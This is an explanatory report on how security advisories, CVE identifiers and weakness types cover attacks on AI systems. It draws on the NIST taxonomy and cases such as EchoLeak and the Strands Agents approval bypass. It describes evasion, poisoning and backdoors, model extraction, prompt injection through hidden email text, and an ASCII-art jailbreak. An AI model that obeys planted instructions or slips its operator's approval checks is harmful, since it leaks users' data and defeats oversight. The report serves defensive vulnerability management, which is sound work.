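# Security advisories and threat intelligence for AI systems: what they cover of adversarial machine learning, and how to act on them

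## How security warnings work, and what counts as an attack on a model

An advisory is a published notice of a security flaw in a named product or service, usually with the affected versions and a remedy. Software makers, government agencies and researchers issue advisories so that organisations using the product can fix the flaw before attackers exploit it. Threat intelligence is a wider practice, which *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) defines as collecting, analysing and sharing information about cyber threats so that organisations can anticipate, detect and respond to attacks. Much of this information reaches security teams through threat-intelligence feeds, which are regularly updated streams of data on attackers, their techniques and the traces they leave.

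Advisories and feeds were developed for conventional software, where a flaw is in code that somebody can rewrite. An AI system contains such code, but it also contains a model that learns its behaviour from data. An attacker can exploit that learned behaviour or the training data itself, which security researchers call an adversarial machine-learning attack. How well existing warnings cover these attacks depends on how those warnings are produced.

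### From a discovered flaw to a ticket

Suppose a researcher finds a bug in a model server, the program that loads a trained model and answers requests over a network. The bug lets an attacker read any file on the machine by sending a crafted request. The model plays no part in this, and a server for photographs with the same bug would leak files too.

The researcher reports the bug privately to the vendor, who confirms it and starts a fix. The flaw now needs a CVE identifier, the unique number that the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives to one publicly disclosed flaw. Organisations called CVE numbering authorities assign these numbers, each within a stated scope. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, whose current version took effect on 25 August 2026, note that a supplier's scope often consists of the products it owns, develops or maintains,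 so the vendor may well assign the number itself. If the vendor refuses to request a number or can't be reached, the discoverer can turn to MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation that acts as a numbering authority of last resort and accepts claims it finds unique and valid under the rules.

Before assigning a number, the authority must decide whether the report describes a vulnerability. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, the numbering authority for software around the Erlang programming language, uses the CVE Program's glossary, which defines a vulnerability as a "weakness in the computational logic found in software and hardware components" that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when someone exploits it. According to the Foundation, the programme deliberately leaves many edge cases to the authority's judgement instead of setting strict rules. The file-reading bug plainly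 fits the definition, but people disagree about whether a weakness in a trained model does.

The authority then reserves a number. Radical Notion's *The CVE Lifecycle* explains that a reserved identifier has no public details, a published one has a description, affected products and references, and a rejected one turned out to be invalid or a duplicate. The vendor normally times its advisory and fixed version to coincide with publication. A published record can still be wrong. According to MITRE, suppliers and third parties dispute records more often after publication than before it, sometimes because the supplier had no process for handling security reports. VulDB, a vulnerability database that assigns numbers itself, warns in *CVE Numbering Authority* that an entry may take several hours to appear in the central listings, and longer at weekends.

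Software can make only limited use of a bare CVE record. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards institute NIST, republishes CVE records and adds data to some of them, which practitioners call enrichment. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the database takes in new records within about an hour, and analysts then add details such as severity scores and affected versions. The additions follow shared formats: a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a weakness type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), and a standard product name from the Common Platform Enumeration (CPE). NIST narrowed its enrichment policy in 2026, so teams cannot assume that every record will get these additions. However, the numbering authority can supply all three at the time of disclosure, as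 *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, from the CVE Program's podcast We Speak CVE, points out.

Finally, a vulnerability scanner inside the organisation lists the software on each machine and compares names and versions with the enriched records. If a machine runs version 2.3 of the model server and the record marks all versions before 2.4 as affected, the scanner reports a match and the team's tracking tool opens a ticket, which is a work item with an owner and a due date. An engineer installs version 2.4, the next scan finds no match, and the ticket closes. The scanner needs a product name and a range of versions to make this comparison, so it can't match a record that lacks either one or detect a weakness that isn't tied to a product and version range.

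### Vulnerabilities, techniques, indicators and incidents

The bug in the model server is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a product. A technique is a method attackers use to exploit such flaws, such as searching the internet for exposed model servers and reading stored passwords from them. The network address they send their requests from is an indicator, a trace that software can match automatically. File hashes and the names of malicious repositories are also indicators. An incident is a specific event, such as attackers stealing the data on a particular company's server on a particular day.

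Advisories and CVE records describe vulnerabilities. MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, covers techniques, and the AI Incident Database, a community archive, covers incidents. Indicators mostly come through threat-intelligence feeds. AI sources often apply these terms more broadly than security sources do. Krawczyk and colleagues describe an AI Vulnerability Database whose categories also include ethics and performance. One of its reports concerns a language model whose rating of a neutral sentence about where a film was shot changed with the country named. The AI Incident Database includes a case in which an autonomous car killed a pedestrian, with no attacker involved. A count of AI incidents therefore cannot be used as a count of attacks.

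An attack on a model can be an incident with a known technique and usable indicators but no obvious vulnerability. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that NIST published as AI 100-2 E2025, describes such a case at VirusTotal, a service that collects and classifies suspicious files. Somebody submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, and the classifier began to mislabel that family. The technique was poisoning, and hashes of the submitted files could have served as indicators, but the vulnerability is much harder to name. The service was updating itself on newly received samples, as its operators intended. There was no buggy release followed by a fixed one, so a security team relying only on product advisories would have had nothing to match against its systems.

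### The attack classes in the NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive AI, which classifies or scores things, from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Within each, they sort attacks by whether the attacker wants to make the system unavailable, make it produce wrong results (a breach of integrity) or extract private information. For generative systems they add misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system will produce.

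**Evasion** means altering an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. In one experiment, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, which caused a sign classifier to misread them. Attackers don't need access to the model's internals. Recent methods succeed by sending the model trial inputs and observing its outputs, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. Real attackers often use simpler methods. Among 4,600 web-page samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial ones, which used tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

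**Poisoning** means tampering with training data or weights so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants. Spammers tried this on Gmail, sending millions of emails to corrupt its spam filter so that later messages would get through. Poisoning that makes a model worse overall usually shows up in its accuracy figures. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model misbehaves only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a small patch in an image.

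**Privacy attacks** extract information about the training data. For example, by querying a model trained on patients with a rare disease, an attacker may work out whether a given person was among them, and so learn the diagnosis. **Model extraction** means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. The taxonomy places it under privacy, although conventional security taxonomies would place it under confidentiality. Researchers first demonstrated it on several commercial prediction services. It is often a step towards another attack, because the attacker can study a good copy at leisure and prepare evasion attacks on the original.

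**Prompt injection** is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. The attacker either types the text into the system (direct injection) or plants it where the system will read it (indirect injection). For example, text planted in a web page can lead an assistant to send a user's private details to a stranger. People also use direct prompts for **misuse**. In one case, researchers drew a forbidden word in ASCII art, a picture made of keyboard characters, and got harmful information that the chatbot withheld when they spelled the word normally.

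**Supply-chain attacks** enter through components that other people made. An attacker might publish a pre-trained model with a backdoor that survives further training on a customer's own data. Attackers can also tamper with datasets. Some publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the data itself, and an attacker can buy domains on the list and replace their content.

The access that each attack requires gives a first indication of which systems it threatens.

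| Attack class | Access the attacker needs | Main NIST identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Control of an input, often with repeated queries | NISTAML.022, .025 |
| Poisoning | Control of some training data or of the weights | NISTAML.011–.013, .021, .023, .024, .026 |
| Privacy attacks on training data | Queries to the model | NISTAML.032–.034, .038 |
| Model extraction | Queries to the model | NISTAML.031 |
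| Direct prompt injection and misuse | Queries to the model | NISTAML.018, .04 |
| Indirect prompt injection | Control of a document or page that the system reads | NISTAML.015 |
| Supply-chain attacks | Control of a model or other component that others adopt | NISTAML.05, .051 |

A team that wants to label its tickets should probably use the class names and treat the identifiers as secondary. In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) complain that the NIST taxonomy's categories overlap. They point out that model poisoning has three identifiers and that two other entries describe the same attack from different angles. NIST announced in June 2025 that it had found an error on a page of the index in Vassilev and colleagues. The Japanese guide also says the NIST document omits adversarial fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains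 a model further to change its behaviour. That is a little harsh, since the document does mention fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals, though it gives the attack no identifier of its own.

### Flaws in the code and weaknesses in what the model has learned

Vassilev and colleagues observe that many AI systems are vulnerable both to adversarial machine-learning attacks and to ordinary attacks, including attacks on the platforms that host them. Their taxonomy covers only the adversarial attacks and leaves the rest to conventional security. This distinction is the most important one for judging what advisories cover.

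The file-reading bug sits in a particular passage of code, affects certain versions of one product, and disappears when the vendor rewrites that passage. The classifier that misreads the road sign, by contrast, has no faulty line to rewrite. One proposed explanation for the misreading is that models rely on image features that help predict the right label but mean nothing to a human eye. An attack prepared on one model also often works on another, so the weakness does not belong neatly to one product and a range of versions. And an attack on a model may work on some attempts and fail on others, whereas the server either leaks files or does not. The natural measure is therefore the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a defined test in which an attack achieves its aim.

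Repair is also less certain. Training a model on adversarial examples makes it more resistant, but usually somewhat less accurate on normal inputs. Many published defences have not lasted. One team circumvented 13 by designing attacks for each defence. Vassilev and colleagues state that no information-theoretic security proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, so the case for most mitigations is only that they seem to work. After such an attack, a vendor can release a better model, but it can seldom promise, as it could for the server, that the new version fixes the problem.

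Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs text that should be data as a command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model receives its developer's instructions and a stranger's web page in the same stream of text, with no equivalent separation.

A single file can contain both kinds of flaw. A downloaded model may contain ordinary malicious code that runs when a program opens the file. Kiribuchi and colleagues list this as code injection and find no counterpart for it in the NIST index. The model's weights may also be poisoned. According to Vassilev and colleagues, scanning model files can deal with some supply-chain risks, but detecting a poisoned model requires new approaches. A clean scan therefore provides evidence about the code in the file but very little about what the model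 has learned.

Many attacks on AI agents, systems in which a language model takes actions through software tools, also exploit both a weakness in the model and a flaw in the program around it. An instruction hidden in an email causes the model to write a harmful command, and the program runs it without human approval. The vendor can patch the program to require approval and publish an ordinary advisory that lists a fixed version, but the model will still be vulnerable to other hidden instructions. Anyone who reads "fixed" in such an advisory should check whether the vendor fixed the program, the model or both.

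### What control SI-5 requires

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, better known as SP 800-53, is the catalogue of safeguards that US federal agencies apply and that many other organisations borrow. Its control SI-5, "Security Alerts, Advisories, and Directives", sets out four duties:

- **Receive** alerts, advisories and directives "on an ongoing basis" from external organisations that the organisation itself names.
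- **Generate** "internal security alerts, advisories, and directives as deemed necessary".
- **Disseminate** them to the people or roles, internal units or outside organisations that it has specified.
- **Implement** security directives "in accordance with established time frames", or else "notify the issuing organization of the degree of noncompliance".

The deadline in the fourth duty applies only to directives, which, unlike advisories, are orders from a body with authority over the recipient, such as the White House budget office for federal agencies. The accompanying discussion lists the US cybersecurity agency CISA as a source of alerts and advisories, and includes supply-chain partners and service providers among the external organisations. For an AI system, these would include the company that hosts the model. An optional enhancement requires the organisation to broadcast alerts internally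 by automated means. NIST notes that responding to an alert may involve changes to governance or business processes as well as to an information system. Withdrawing a model from a sensitive task would be one such process change.

The SI-5 control has been stable. NIST did not list it among the changes when it revised parts of the catalogue in August 2025. FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity* listed the same duties in 2026; it is a page from the US government's programme for approving cloud services.

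SI-5 is not limited to flaws in code, but it does not mention models. The organisation chooses its own list of external sources, so it could name CISA and its operating-system vendor, read everything they send, and formally satisfy the first duty without receiving a warning about poisoning or evasion. An assessor checking whether the control works for an AI system should start with that list.

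## Which AI flaws receive a CVE identifier

Most of the sources a team might name under SI-5 either publish CVE records or build on them, so a flaw without an identifier may never reach the team's tools and may fall outside its formal duties. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, observed that when US government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean "in the NVD", and the NVD accepts only flaws with a CVE identifier. Numbering authorities have considerable discretion over whether to treat a weakness in a trained model as a vulnerability, and their decision can therefore affect whether a team learns of the weakness and is required to address it.

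### How the assignment rules apply to AI

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow the "violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A model can violate an implicit policy without containing a faulty line of code, so this wording can cover more AI flaws than the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's phrase about "computational logic". The wording and rule numbers here come from version 4.0 of the program's rules, in force from August 2024. Anyone disputing a decision should check them against the August 2026 version.

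Several rules favour assigning a number. An authority may not base its decision solely on a product's use of AI (rule 4.2.3). It should assign a number whether or not a fix exists (4.2.7), and it should accept a supplier's own finding that its product is vulnerable (4.1.1). If an authority still can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign a number so that people can refer to the problem (4.4.3).

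Other rules exclude flaws that matter to anyone defending an AI system. Getting past a detector does not normally count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect the pattern in question (4.1.7), which probably rules out much evasion of spam filters and malware classifiers. An authority also should not assign an identifier to a flaw in a product that was never publicly available (4.2.10), so a bank that trains its own fraud model won't find that model's weaknesses in any CVE record.

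The hardest rule to apply is 4.2.14, which covers products that are vulnerable because they rely on another product's functionality. If that functionality can be used securely, each vulnerable implementation gets its own identifier; otherwise, they all share one. For AI, the outcome depends on whether a developer can use an untrustworthy model safely. This is partly possible with a language model, because the application can keep the model away from private data or ask a person before it acts. That suggests a separate identifier for each application that omits such precautions. Precautions are much harder to find for an image classifier that has to accept pictures from strangers.

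On this reading, the rules probably lead to the following outcomes.

| Flaw | Likely outcome | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in a model server or file loader | Identifier for that software | Ordinary definition |
| Application that leaks data when its model obeys a hidden instruction | Identifier for the application | Definition, 4.2.14 |
| Evasion of a spam or malware classifier | Usually none | 4.1.7 |
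| Published model that an attacker has tampered with | At the authority's discretion | 4.1.9 |
| File that an attacker wrote as malware from the start | None | 4.1.8 |
| Flaw in a model that never left the organisation | None | 4.2.10 |
| Weakness common to all models trained in the same way | One shared identifier, or none | 4.2.14 |

The supplier normally has the first chance to assign a CVE identifier. If the flaw is already public and the supplier refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether to assign one (4.2.1). A researcher can therefore still get a decision from a Root when an AI vendor dismisses their public report as expected behaviour. If the flaw is not yet public, the researcher has to use the CVE Program's dispute procedure.

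The Program also has an AI Working Group, formed in August 2024 according to *No CVE, No Problem*, an article by the security vendor Zafran. The CVE Board (2025) heard in January that the group was drafting a document on when AI-related flaws should get identifiers. In October the group brought the CVE Board (2025) a draft playbook for organisations that release AI-enabled products, covering prompt injection and bugs in the way programs load model files. The group emphasised that most issues arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves. Board members discussed whether to publish a white paper or a blog post, and saw a need for precise guidance separating vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. A playbook can guide authorities, but a team should cite the rules in a dispute. News of "CVE and AI" often concerns a different subject. In July, for example, the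 CVE Program (2026) held a public forum on AI tools that find flaws in software and the volume of reports they generate.

### NVIDIA's argument for leaving models out

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends the working group's view in detail. Before a model is assigned an identifier, NVIDIA, which supplies AI software as well as chips, would ask whether the model has failed at its intended task in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA answers no to both in almost all cases, because anyone with unrestricted access to a model can attempt extraction, evasion and other known attacks. A record for each model would only repeat that models are open to these attacks.

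NVIDIA then identifies where the fault lies in each class of attack. Extraction succeeds because a service allows unlimited queries or returns too much detail, such as the raw scores behind an answer. When a model reveals training data, NVIDIA considers the model to be behaving as expected and holds that the surrounding system should monitor queries or apply differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the output. In evasion, the model applies its parameters as trained, and the application fails to detect or contain the hostile input. When opening a model file runs malicious code, the fault lies in the file format or the framework. For example, files in Python's pickle format can execute code as they load, and converting the model to a safe format removes the risk without changing the weights.

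NVIDIA makes one exception, for models in which an attacker has planted a backdoor by deliberately poisoning the training data. The resulting weights are a distinct file that people can identify and track, so a CVE identifier may be useful. Even then, NVIDIA often prefers checks on where data and models came from. The exception fits rule 4.1.9, under which an authority may treat a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to become malicious.

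The argument about file loading is hard to fault, but the one about data leakage is weaker. Developers commonly apply differential privacy while training a model, so the fix may require a new model after all. NVIDIA also holds that CVE identifiers exist to track discrete, fixable weaknesses, but the CVE Program tells authorities to assign them whether or not a fix exists.

Much of NVIDIA's case rests on a comparison with blind SQL injection, in which an attacker reads data out of a database one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the fault lies in the application that passes on unsafe queries. The comparison fits extraction well, because a service can hide its scores and limit the number of queries, but it fits evasion badly, because an application cannot reliably filter out hostile images. CERT/CC, the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of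 security flaws, warns that defences which pre-process a model's input do not work against an attacker who knows about them.

Spring and colleagues cite a CVE record that would be hard to exclude using NVIDIA's questions. CVE-2019-8760 is a flaw in Apple's Face ID login, which Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". The model had a security task, the flaw was in one supplier's product, and the remedy was a better model. Apple released no details, so outsiders cannot judge how much the new models improved. Still, NVIDIA's position works better as a default for general-purpose models than for a model that controls access.

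### The argument that software reporting cannot serve AI

Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues share NVIDIA's main premise in *Position* (figures as of June 2025). They see little value in repeatedly recording that a given model is vulnerable to evasion, because evasion may affect any model that takes inputs. But NVIDIA concludes that the CVE system should remain limited to applications, while they conclude that AI security needs its own reporting system and that applying existing methods is "doomed to fail".

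Their second reason is confidentiality. Outsiders can often inspect the vulnerable part of a conventional program, but companies withhold their models and data, so an outsider may be unable to reproduce or verify an attack. The third is ownership. A model may behave badly because of polluted data, weights that another company supplied, or code that introduced the weakness during training. It may be impossible to prove which of these was the cause, and each party can pass responsibility to the next. Reuse makes this worse, because the same weakness may matter in one application and be harmless in another. An attacker who makes a vision system confuse red with green endangers people in a self-driving car, but at a supermarket checkout the system only misidentifies apples.

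Bieringer and colleagues want reports to record which weaknesses attackers exploit, along with details of the model and the system around it. For attacks that vendors can't fix promptly, they suggest that organisations collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, which would give providers time to prepare. To get around confidentiality, they propose reproducing the cause of an incident on a public model. For example, if a certain string makes a private language model repeat its training data, a demonstration on an open model would let other providers test their own models. They acknowledge that this only works if somebody has identified the cause correctly.

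The confidentiality argument is weaker than Bieringer and colleagues claim. A CVE record needs an affected product, a type of flaw, a description and a public reference, but not source code, and vendors of closed software routinely publish such records. A vendor can announce a flaw in a confidential model even though outsiders can't check the claim. Bieringer and colleagues also concede that CVE records can matter for machine learning, citing CVE-2023-25661 in TensorFlow, a widely used framework.

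Ownership is the more serious problem. The CVE Program has authorities of last resort, so it can always find somebody to issue a number, but issuing one doesn't mean that anyone can retrain a model that thousands of others have adapted. Their demand for records of actual exploitation is also reasonable, but those would be incident reports, which CVE records were never meant to be. A team can accept that demand and still use CVE records for the applications they cover.

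### What happens if algorithms or models get identifiers

Spring and colleagues considered what would happen if the CVE Program assigned identifiers below the application level. They began with learning algorithms, using CERT/CC vulnerability note VU#425163, which three of them had helped write. The note, published in March 2020, covers neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. An attacker can alter an input by a small amount so that the network gives it a different label of the attacker's choosing. CERT/CC estimated that this takes from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time.

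The note looks like an advisory but lists no vendor, affected versions or CVE identifier. CERT/CC recommended training and testing models on adversarial examples and adding other defences around the models, but it knew of no specific practical solution, and the weakness remained unfixed.

Spring and colleagues concluded that the CVE rules then in force recommended assigning an identifier, although the case for calling the weakness a vulnerability depended partly on the numbering authority's discretion. Because no secure way to train by gradient descent was known, all affected products would have shared a single identifier, under a provision that remains in rule 4.2.14. CVE-2004-2761, which covers a weakness in the MD5 algorithm for computing digital fingerprints, was a precedent. Yet several of them, and several CERT/CC analysts, thought the problem belonged in a catalogue of weakness types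 instead.

Their reluctance makes sense given how the rest of the security world uses the identifier. Nobody owns gradient descent the way a standards body maintains MD5, so there is no supplier to notify. Severity is also hard to score, because CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case, and an algorithm may end up in a car as easily as in a photo album. Spring and colleagues assumed a remote, easily automated attack that could make a car crash, and arrived at the maximum score of 10.0. The published note shows a score of 0, with every component left blank, and neither score would help a team decide what to do.

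A CVE identifier for a flaw in a learning algorithm might never match anything in an organisation's inventory, because vendors rarely disclose which algorithm a product uses and a simple scan is unlikely to reveal it. If a team did find affected systems by hand, it would have no patch to install. The ticket would stay open indefinitely, even though the organisation's policy may well require it to close known vulnerabilities by a deadline.

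In their other experiment, Spring and colleagues imagined an identifier for particular trained models. Researchers had designed a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two person detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, both trained on COCO, a public image collection. The imaginary record, called "CVE-tee" in the paper, would list downloadable versions of those detectors.

Assigning a CVE identifier to a specific model file has some advantages over assigning one to gradient descent. A model file is a definite product with a version, and some stay in use for years. The advice can also be more specific. For example, an operator worried about a printed T-shirt that fools its cameras could impose a dress code or switch to infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is much harder to make than a printed shirt. A warning about gradient descent would be too general to include either measure.

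The main problem with assigning CVE identifiers to models is the number of records. All trained models of the time were vulnerable to an attacker who understood their defences, so every machine-learning system would have had at least one unresolved identifier. One algorithm produces many models, people convert and adapt the popular ones, and somebody would have to decide which of the resulting models share a flaw. Most of these records would probably be rated critical. Spring and colleagues also feared that researchers would stop sharing models if publishing one led to a CVE record they could not resolve. Their estimate of at most several hundred model records a year now looks far too low, because they made it in 2020, before developers began publishing adapted language models in very large numbers.

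The paper does not firmly recommend for or against assigning CVE identifiers to AI flaws. Its more useful result is that assigning an identifier is easier than finding and repairing the affected systems, and that both of those tasks become harder the less the CVE record is tied to a specific application.

### What vendors fixed in four numbered flaws

In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) classed only about 1.57% of some 128,000 CVE records as relevant to AI. But attacks on models do appear in the CVE list, usually under the name of the product that contained the model.

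**CVE-2019-20634** concerns the extraction of a spam model. Proofpoint Email Protection, a filter for company mail, wrote its spam scores into message headers. An attacker could obtain these headers from the bounce messages that some mail servers send when a recipient does not exist. The attacker could then train a copy of the model on the scores and use it to work out which emails the original would favour.

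In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint recommended a setting that rejects mail for invalid recipients, which prevents such bounces, and offered another to remove the scores from the headers. Neither setting alters the model. Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10 and argued that customers had other protection, because it updated its spam rules every five minutes and most customers also used a newer engine that adapted to each recipient and was not vulnerable to this attack. It still classed the remedy as a temporary fix in its severity rating.

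The case supports NVIDIA's view that extraction depends on what the application reveals. It also shows that such a flaw fits poorly into vulnerability records. In the original entry, CVE Program's *CVE 2019 20634*, the fields for vendor, product and version hold only "n/a". The description in NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) covers the product "through 2019-09-08", whereas Proofpoint lists all versions as affected. An engineer who took that date as a cut-off would wrongly clear a later installation that still exposed its scores, so somebody has to check the settings before closing the ticket.

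**CVE-2025-32711**, known as EchoLeak, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents to answer questions. Researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send internal data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

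Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The CVE Program has a tag for flaws in products that exist only as hosted services, but a customer's scanner has no local version to check. Copilot customers should treat EchoLeak as fixed but indirect prompt injection as a continuing risk, because blocking one route by which data leaves does not stop a model from following instructions in the text it retrieves.

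**CVE-2024-3303** is closer to a conventional advisory. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (a restricted discussion of a bug or task) from the Enterprise Edition of GitLab, a software development platform. GitLab fixed the flaw in versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. As with the file-reading bug in the model server, a scanner can find unpatched versions and an administrator can upgrade them. The fix is evidence that GitLab closed this leak, not that the underlying language model resists injection any better, so a team that connects the same model to another store of private data has to assess that connection separately.

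**CVE-2026-78379** is a flaw in the tools package for Strands Agents, Amazon's open-source kit for building AI agents. The package includes one tool that runs Python on the host machine and another that calls several tools in a single batch. The Python tool asks the operator for approval before it runs anything, as AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) explains. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-78379 Detail*, a crafted prompt could bypass this approval and run an attacker's code by passing an extra argument, `non_interactive_mode`, through the batch tool. Versions before 0.8.5 are affected.

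AWS assigned the identifier to the bypass of the approval step, a flaw in ordinary program logic that a developer can correct. The identifier does not cover the model's tendency to follow the crafted prompt. Three weeks earlier, AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026) had described much the same problem in another tool from the package, one that runs operating-system commands. There the model could set a parameter called `non_interactive`, which an attacker could exploit through untrusted content that the agent read. Two bypasses in one month suggest that anyone using such a package should look for every setting the model can control, as well as install each update.

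### The weakness types for AI

An entry on the CWE list of weakness types describes a kind of mistake that may occur in any product, so it needs no vendor or version. It therefore suits general weaknesses in models better than a CVE record does. Cisco notes that developers should ideally address these weaknesses during design and development. A team cannot learn from a CWE entry that it is affected, because that requires a record for a specific product.

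**CWE-1039** covers evasion. It applies to products that use machine learning to recognise things such as images or sounds but don't properly detect or handle inputs that someone has altered to cause a wrong result. It concerns only how a product handles inputs during use, so it excludes poisoned training data and stolen models. Spring and colleagues compared it with a published list of 11 deliberate ways to make machine learning fail and found that it matched one, so they expected that CWE would need at least ten more entries.

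**CWE-1427**, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", covers prompt injection. It describes the mistake of building a prompt from outside data so that the language model cannot tell that data from the developer's instructions. The word "neutralization" comes from older entries on injection into databases and web pages. Programmers have dependable ways to make input harmless in those systems, but not in language model prompts. The entry does not cover how much damage the application allows once an injection succeeds, which is often the part a developer can do most about.

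**CWE-1426**, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", applies when a product passes on or acts on a generative model's output without adequate checks, for example by executing a command the model wrote. The entry is very broad. It covers output that may breach a security, content or privacy policy, whether the cause is an attacker's instruction, a backdoor or a mistake by the model. It does not cover classifiers or other predictive models.

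None of the three covers poisoning, model extraction or the recovery of training data, so analysts have to improvise. NIST filed the extraction of Proofpoint's spam model under CWE-697, "Incorrect Comparison", a type for faulty comparisons in programs. Someone searching for attacks on models is unlikely to look there. The description in the Strands record opens with the title of CWE-1427 almost word for word, although AWS describes the flaw as a consent bypass. A search for CWE-1427 should find such records, but an engineer has to read the vendor's bulletin to learn which part of the system the vendor repaired.

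## How much of the adversarial threat the vulnerability databases record

A CVE record has no field that marks a flaw as AI-related, so anyone who wants to count recorded attacks on models has to sort the records first. Weakness types are an unreliable way to do this because numbering authorities and analysts apply them unevenly. GCVE's *CWE-1039*, a European database's list of records filed under the evasion type, includes CVE-2023-20071. That flaw lets an attacker bypass the policies configured in Snort, the engine that inspects network traffic in several Cisco products. It is an ordinary filter bypass, not an attack on a trained model. A search by weakness type would also miss misfiled cases such as the extraction of Proofpoint's spam model.

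### What the largest count found

Maugeri used a system of language-model agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into three categories: unrelated to AI, a conventional flaw in the AI supply chain, or adversarial AI. The agents followed an actor-critic pattern, in which one proposes an answer and another criticises it. The system then mapped the adversarial records to the attack classes of the NIST taxonomy.

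About 2,010 records, or 1.57% of the total, were relevant to AI. About 1,340 (1.05% of the total) described conventional flaws in the AI supply chain. Only about 670 in almost five years (0.52% of the total, or one in every 190 records) had adversarial implications. Most of the recent effort to disclose such flaws dates from 2024 onwards.

The file-reading bug in a model server clearly belongs in the supply-chain category, but many records are harder to classify. For example, exploiting the Strands Agents flaw requires a crafted prompt, but AWS fixed it by repairing ordinary program logic, so a classifier could reasonably call it adversarial or conventional. So not all 670 records describe known weaknesses in what models have learned, and the number that do is probably much smaller.

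Counts of rare categories are also very sensitive to classification errors. If the agents wrongly labelled just 0.25% of the other records as adversarial, an excellent error rate for most purposes, they would produce about 320 false entries, nearly half the total. Errors in the other direction would leave out real cases. The method is not precise enough to support two decimal places in the shares, so "around half a percent" is a safer way to quote the result.

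The breakdown by attack class is probably less reliable than the total. Maugeri's agents had to choose among the classes of Vassilev and colleagues, some of which overlap. At a CVE Program forum in July 2026, Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University presented research on a similar task, using language models to assign weakness types to vulnerable code. According to the CVE Program's notes, the models often recognised the right family of weakness but chose the wrong specific type.

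Maugeri concludes that some NIST classes are underrepresented and need more research and more detailed reports. A class can have few records because attackers rarely use the technique, because nobody reports it, or because the assignment rules exclude it. A count of records can't distinguish these causes, so a low count doesn't mean the risk is low. From the rules alone, we would expect few records of attacks that evade spam and malware filters, and almost none of attacks that poison models companies build for themselves.

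The brevity of the records also limits the study. Maugeri recommends that later studies add the full text of advisories and related entries from catalogues of weaknesses and attack patterns, and use more advanced language models. Maugeri presented the study in October 2025, so it also omits the end of that year and all of 2026.

Some evidence suggests that developers meet many more security problems than the CVE list contains. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) examined developers' discussions on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. It found that reported security issues grew exponentially, far outpacing formal CVE reporting, and sorted the issues into 32 types across software, external tools, models and data. However, each discussion can't be counted as a missing CVE record, because a discussion is not a confirmed vulnerability and the classifier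 that selected the discussions was good but imperfect. It scored 0.79 on a correlation measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

### Why other counts run from 13 to more than 2,000

Security vendors' own counts differ enormously. In Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues count 2,130 AI-related CVE records in 2025. Expel, which sells security monitoring, tracks more than 1,250. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* found four for 2024 and 13 for 2025 by the time it was written.

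| Source | Records | Period | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maugeri | About 2,010, of which about 670 adversarial | 2021 to 2025 | Records that language-model agents judged relevant to AI |
| Girnus and colleagues (vendor) | 2,130 | 2025 | A broad group that includes AI agents and tool servers |
| Expel (vendor) | Over 1,250 | Records it was tracking when it published | Records spanning 50 AI vendors |
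| Fluency Security (vendor) | 13 | Part of 2025 | AI frameworks and their implementations, without secondary tools |

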